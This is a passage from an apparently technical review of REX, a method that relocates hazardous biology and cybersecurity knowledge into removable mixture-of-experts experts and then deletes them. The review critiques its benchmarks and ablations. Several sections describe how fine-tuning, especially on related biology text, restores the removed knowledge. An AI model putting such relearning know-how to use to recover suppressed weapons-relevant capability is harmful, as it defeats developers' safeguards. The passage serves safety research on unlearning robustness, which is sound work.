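DEMix, GRAM, NULLs and similar designs require developers to decide before training which parts of the model they may later want to remove. A developer who already has a trained model can't use these designs to move its knowledge of virology into a module. Jin and colleagues try to separate the knowledge afterwards with REX (Relocating into Removable EXperts), which adds experts to a trained mixture-of-experts model, trains the router to use them for hazardous text, and then deletes them. SEUF, by Zhuang and colleagues, instead overwrites an expert that stays in the model.

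Jin and colleagues tested REX on three open models (Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, Intern-S2 and Gemma-4-26B-A4B), separately for biology and cybersecurity. Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2 have 256 experts in each of 40 layers, Gemma 4 has 128 in each of 30, and all three use eight per token. They took the forget data from the WMDP forget sets and used educational web text as general data.

### Copying experts and weakening the originals

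REX adds eight experts to every layer, each a copy of an existing one. To choose which experts to copy, Jin and colleagues count how often the router selects each expert $i$ on hazardous and on general text, and compute the difference:

$$\Delta_i = f_i^{\text{harm}} - f_i^{\text{gen}} .$$

Suppose the router selects one expert for 30% of hazardous tokens and 28% of general ones, and a second expert for 15% and 3%. REX copies the second because its difference is larger (12 points against 2), even though the router selects the first more often. Each copy keeps its original's row in the router matrix and gets a little random noise.

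Copying leaves the same knowledge in two places, and at full strength the originals would compete with the copies for hazardous text. Jin and colleagues therefore weaken the eight originals by scaling them by a fixed factor, between 0.3 and 0.7 depending on the model and domain.

The model then trains on both hazardous and general text. This training uses about 270 million tokens for biology in Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2, but only about 12 million for cybersecurity, where the forget set is much smaller. Hazardous text updates only the new experts and the routers. General text runs without the new experts and updates the original experts and the routers. Attention, embeddings and the shared experts stay frozen.

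Shilov and colleagues used the same kind of gradient mask in SGTM, but during pretraining, before the model had learned the unwanted knowledge. In a finished model, a mask can keep new hazardous knowledge out of the original experts, but it doesn't remove what they already know. REX relies on the original experts forgetting that knowledge, which should happen gradually because they now train only on general text.

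Localising behaviour with masks is easier when the behaviour is new. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) describes experiments that route newly learned behaviour into adapters on frozen pretrained models with up to 32 billion weights. The frozen weights cannot learn the behaviour, and they contain no older version of it to move.

"Relocation" overstates what REX does in most of its tests. In four of the six combinations of model and domain, including biology in Qwen3.5, Jin and colleagues set the learning rate of the new experts to zero. Hazardous text therefore trained only the routers during this stage, and the new experts remained slightly noisy copies of the originals, containing no knowledge that the originals lacked.

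### Training the router

Two extra loss terms train the router on when to use the new experts. Let $\bar z$ be the average share of the routing weight that goes to them, and let $[u]_+=\max(u,0)$. For Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2, the *mass loss* is $6\,[0.75-\bar z]_+$ on hazardous text and $[\bar z-0.02]_+$ on general text. This penalises the router when the new experts get less than 75% of the weight on hazardous text or more than 2% on general text. Gemma 4 uses a lower minimum of 65% on hazardous text, with a weaker penalty for falling below it.

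A new expert with very little weight can still take one of the eight places for a general token and push out an expert that the token needs. This cannot happen during relocation, because general text runs without the new experts, but it can happen once training is over. The *rank loss* therefore acts on the selection itself:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}} = \operatorname{mean}\left[\max\left(0,\ \delta-(s_K-h_{\max})\right)\right].$$

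Here $s_K$ is the eighth-highest score among the original experts, $h_{\max}$ is the highest score among the new ones, and the margin $\delta$ is 0.1. If $s_K$ is 2.0, the loss is zero only when every new expert scores 1.9 or less.

After training, the new experts received 65–76% of the routing weight on hazardous biology text, up from 17–27% at the start. On cybersecurity text, their share was only 35–47%. In Intern-S2's biology version, they also received about 20% of the weight on general text, ten times the ceiling.

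### From relocation to release

The remaining steps combine deletion with RMU, the unlearning method that scrambles hidden states on forget data:

1. Delete the new experts and their router rows from the model, but keep a copy of them.
2. Apply a light round of RMU to the feed-forward weights of three early layers. The result is the public base model.
3. Reattach the deleted experts and fine-tune the whole model to follow instructions, using 250 million tokens.
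4. Delete the new experts again. The model without them is for the public, and the model with them is for vetted users.

Like GRAM, REX produces both versions from a single training run, but it can start from an already pretrained model. The version for vetted users scored 2.3 to 6.0 points lower on WMDP than the original model after the same fine-tuning.

The table follows WMDP accuracy through these steps. Chance is 25%.

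| Model and domain | Original | New experts deleted | After RMU | After fine-tuning and final deletion | MMLU, original → final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, biology | 83.2 | 62.9 | 32.4 | 42.8 | 82.4 → 78.7 |
| Intern-S2, biology | 83.4 | 64.3 | 29.6 | 55.0 | 85.0 → 82.5 |
| Gemma 4, biology | 78.9 | 70.2 | 33.6 | 41.3 | 74.3 → 70.5 |
| Qwen3.5, cybersecurity | 57.6 | 43.2 | 28.2 | 27.3 | 82.4 → 81.3 |
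| Intern-S2, cybersecurity | 58.9 | 45.1 | 26.3 | 29.8 | 85.0 → 84.0 |
| Gemma 4, cybersecurity | 50.8 | 48.1 | 29.4 | 34.0 | 74.3 → 73.3 |

Jin and colleagues compared REX with nine post-hoc unlearning methods, leaving out those that ruined a model's general ability. Before fine-tuning, REX had the lowest WMDP score in three of the six cases and was within 5 points of the lowest in the others. After the models from every method were fine-tuned in the same way, REX had the lowest score in all six cases. Its score was lower than the best competitor's by 19.5 to 33.2 points in biology and 1.5 to 13.3 points in cybersecurity.

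The damage to general ability was moderate. On school science questions, sentence completion and grade-school maths, the final models scored at most 6 points below the fine-tuned originals. The worst temporary loss was in Gemma 4's cybersecurity version, whose maths score fell from 71.4% to 53.6% before fine-tuning and then recovered to 69.9%. Jin and colleagues report in their abstract that MMLU changes by less than 3 points on Qwen3.5, but this compares the base model with and without the new experts. The public base model scored 5.2 points lower than the original model.

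### What excision does and what the cleanup does

Most of the drop in WMDP scores comes from the RMU cleanup. In Intern-S2, relocation lowered biology accuracy from 83.4% to 79.4%. Excision, the deletion of the new experts, then lowered it by 15.1 points to 64.3%, and the RMU cleanup lowered it by another 34.7 points to 29.6%. Across the six cases, the cleanup accounts for between half and seven-eighths of the total drop.

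Excision had the smallest effect in Gemma 4, where it lowered accuracy by 6.0 points in biology and 1.5 in cybersecurity. Each Gemma 4 layer also has a feed-forward network that processes every token and stays frozen during relocation. Hazardous knowledge in that network would remain after any expert was deleted, which may be why REX removed so little.

RMU alone removed much of the same accuracy. When Jin and colleagues applied the same RMU cleanup to the original models, biology accuracy in Intern-S2 fell to 33.3%, so relocation and excision improved the result by only 3.7 points. The improvement was larger in Qwen3.5 (9.2 points) and Gemma 4 (14.9 points).

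A control experiment shows that the effect of excision is specific to the new experts. After relocation in Intern-S2, Jin and colleagues deleted eight random original experts per layer instead of the new ones, using five random seeds. Biology accuracy stayed at 78.9% on average, compared with 64.3% when they deleted the new experts, and MMLU was the same in both cases. But this is a weak control, because the new experts carry most of the routing weight on hazardous text, while eight random experts would carry about 1%. Deleting original experts that carry as much routing weight on that text would be a harder test.

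Another experiment removed parts of the relocation procedure to see which ones mattered. The figures are for biology in Intern-S2, before any cleanup.

| Relocation procedure | WMDP before excision (%) | WMDP after excision (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 79.4 | 64.3 |
| New experts not masked on general text | 80.7 | 65.9 |
| No router losses | 84.0 | 70.2 |
| Gradient mask only | 84.2 | 68.4 |

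Excision lowers the score by 14 to 16 points under every procedure, and by slightly more with the gradient mask alone than with the complete method. The complete method has a lower final score because the whole model was already worse at the questions before excision. The added mechanisms therefore seem to weaken the model's knowledge of biology in general without concentrating more of it in the removable experts. Jin and colleagues instead interpret the last column as evidence that these mechanisms help to move knowledge out of the original experts. Each procedure was run only once, so differences of a point or two mean little.

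### Whether the new experts hold the knowledge

Jin and colleagues also give a much larger figure for excision. When they reattached the new experts to Qwen3.5's cleaned base model, biology accuracy rose from 32.4% to 80.8%. They conclude that these experts store the hazardous knowledge.

That is hard to reconcile with the result before the cleanup, when deleting the same experts lowered accuracy by only 18.9 points, from 81.8% to 62.9%. The experts did not change in between, so they cannot have gained knowledge worth another 29.5 points.

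More likely, the new experts let most hazardous text bypass the weights that RMU changed. RMU alters the feed-forward weights of layers 7–9 so that they scramble the hidden states on this text. When the new experts are attached, the router sends most of the text to undamaged copies of those weights in the same layers. Later layers then receive usable hidden states and can apply the knowledge they still hold. Researchers could check this by reattaching the new experts in layers 7–9 only. If most of the accuracy returned, the other layers must have kept the knowledge.

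### The share of removal that survives fine-tuning

To measure how well removal lasts, Jin and colleagues compute the *kept share*:

$$\text{kept share} = \frac{W_{\text{original}}-W_{\text{after}}}{W_{\text{original}}-W_{\text{before}}},$$

where $W$ is WMDP accuracy, and "before" and "after" refer to the 250 million tokens of fine-tuning. For biology in Qwen3.5, the figures are

$$\text{REX: } \frac{83.2-42.8}{83.2-32.4}\approx 80\%, \qquad \text{RMU: } \frac{83.2-78.3}{83.2-44.1}\approx 13\%.$$

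The share should be read alongside the final accuracy, because a method that barely lowers the score can still keep all of that small reduction. NPO lowered the same model's score only to 76.4%, and the score after fine-tuning was 76.0%, a kept share of 106%.

The bigger problem with the comparison is that only REX has a removal step after fine-tuning. The developers fine-tune the REX model with the removable experts attached and then delete them. The other methods have no removable part, so their unlearning ends before fine-tuning starts.

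Jin and colleagues regard this as the strength of the design. During fine-tuning, the router keeps sending text related to the hazardous domain to the new experts, so deleting those experts also removes what the model learned from that text. The detour may also help. While the new experts are attached, the model can answer biology questions without repairing the scrambled layers, so those layers are still scrambled when the developers delete the experts.

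But a developer who controls the model could apply RMU after fine-tuning it, as Li and colleagues recommended when they introduced RMU. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) makes a similar suggestion for K-FADE, a post-hoc method whose update developers can reapply after fine-tuning with little compute. Jin and colleagues did not test this order. If RMU worked as well on the fine-tuned models as it did on the base models, it would leave biology accuracy at about 44% in Qwen3.5, 37% in Intern-S2 and 29% in Gemma 4, compared with final scores of 43%, 55% and 41% for REX. REX would have a clear lead only for cybersecurity in Intern-S2, with 30% against RMU's 36%. This rough estimate suggests that much of REX's advantage could come from when the removal happens.

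### Fine-tuning the model that users download

Someone who downloads the public model doesn't have the deleted experts and can only fine-tune what is left. Jin and colleagues tested this case in their ablations by fine-tuning the public base model directly, with the same data and settings. The table gives WMDP accuracy, and the last column shows the lowest score among the competing methods that left the model usable.

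| Model and domain | Public base model | Fine-tuned directly | Fine-tuned with experts attached, then deleted | Best competitor, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, biology | 32.4 | 63.0 | 42.8 | 76.0 |
| Intern-S2, biology | 29.6 | 64.6 | 55.0 | 75.6 |
| Gemma 4, biology | 33.6 | 55.7 | 41.3 | 60.8 |
| Qwen3.5, cybersecurity | 28.2 | 35.9 | 27.3 | 40.6 |
| Intern-S2, cybersecurity | 26.3 | 35.9 | 29.8 | 40.1 |
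| Gemma 4, cybersecurity | 29.4 | 35.7 | 34.0 | 35.5 |

For biology in Qwen3.5, the kept share falls from 80% to 40%. REX still beats the other methods in five of the six cases, but by 4 to 13 points instead of up to 33. It has no advantage in Gemma 4's cybersecurity version.

Direct fine-tuning brought two models back almost exactly to their accuracy before the RMU cleanup. Qwen3.5 returned to 63.0% in biology, compared with 62.9% after excision alone, and Intern-S2 returned to 64.6%, compared with 64.3%. Fine-tuning seems to have undone RMU and left the effect of excision intact, but two close matches don't prove this, and the other four models recovered less. Fine-tuning a model after excision but without the cleanup would show how durable excision is by itself.

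This was also a mild test, because Jin and colleagues had removed the life-science portions of the fine-tuning data. The Qwen3.5 base model still gained 30.6 points in biology, so its weights must have contained a good deal of the knowledge. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) calls it "benign relearning" when a model recovers knowledge through training on harmless text that does not overlap with the forgotten material.

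An attacker would fine-tune on biology text. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* tests this with the non-hazardous biology papers that accompany WMDP and a small part of the forget set. Nearly all the WMDP biology performance returned within 200 training steps. K-FADE resisted fine-tuning on Wikipedia text better than the other methods, but was still vulnerable to related documents. Resistance to fine-tuning on unrelated text is therefore weak evidence of resistance to this kind of attack, and Jin and colleagues report no fine-tuning on forget data. They also don't compare their model with one trained on filtered data, which would be very expensive to train at this size.

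They also do not fine-tune the final public model a second time. If the scrambling persists in that model because the experts were attached during fine-tuning, a user's own fine-tuning could undo it, and biology accuracy in Qwen3.5 might rise from 42.8% towards 63%.

### Losses in biology and health

The MMLU averages hide a large loss in subjects close to the removed domain. Jin and colleagues separated the ten biology and health subjects from the rest of the test:

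| Model, biology version | Biology and health: original | Public base model | Final public model | Other subjects: original → final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 86.9 | 66.9 | 72.8 | 81.7 → 79.7 |
| Intern-S2 | 88.7 | 68.2 | 76.8 | 84.4 → 83.5 |
| Gemma 4 | 81.5 | 59.8 | 66.5 | 73.1 → 71.2 |

These subjects make up 15% of the questions but account for 57–75% of the points the base models lost. Removing cybersecurity had a similar effect on the four computer science subjects, where Qwen3.5's score fell from 81.8% to 58.5% and recovered only to 65.3%.

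When Jin and colleagues applied the same RMU cleanup to the original Intern-S2, it kept 85.8% on biology and health, against 68.2% for the REX base model. They argue that RMU alone suppresses answers to the hazardous questions and leaves the related knowledge in place, while excision removes both. They may be right, but developers who want to remove weapons knowledge usually still want the model to know medicine. The two models' WMDP scores differ by only 3.7 points, so before fine-tuning, the extra loss of 17.6 points in biology and health is hard to justify. REX's advantage is clearer after fine-tuning, since the RMU model returns to 81.0% on WMDP biology.

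The choice of general data may explain part of the loss. REX copies and weakens the experts that the router uses more for WMDP's biology papers than for educational web text. Many of these probably handle biology in general, because most web text is about other subjects. Adding ordinary biology papers to the general data would select experts used specifically for hazardous topics, and would also train the original experts on harmless biology. Roland and colleagues took a similar precaution with GRAM by including ordinary scientific papers in the general text.

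### One set of experts for two domains

*Safin-1.5* (2026), a report from Shanghai AI Laboratory, where Jin and colleagues also work, applies REX to another model with 35 billion weights. Each layer has one set of 16 removable experts for both biology and cybersecurity. The public base model scored 36.2% on WMDP biology and 29.5% on WMDP cybersecurity, compared with 82.6% and 58.3% for the original model.

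Fine-tuning with the experts attached raised the scores only to 40.8% and 32.5%, for a kept share of 90% in both domains. When the researchers fine-tuned the public base model directly, the kept share in biology was 40%, the same as in Qwen3.5. It was 3.4% when they applied the same RMU recipe to the original model. The knowledge also stayed removed after a later round of safety training, again with the experts attached. The scores were then 43.7% and 33.2%.

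*Safin-1.5* stores both domains in the same removable experts, so a single deletion removes both. Access is less precise than with GRAM's separate modules, because anyone who receives the experts gets both domains. Separate access would require a set of experts for each domain, and the router would have to distinguish the two domains from each other as well as from general text.
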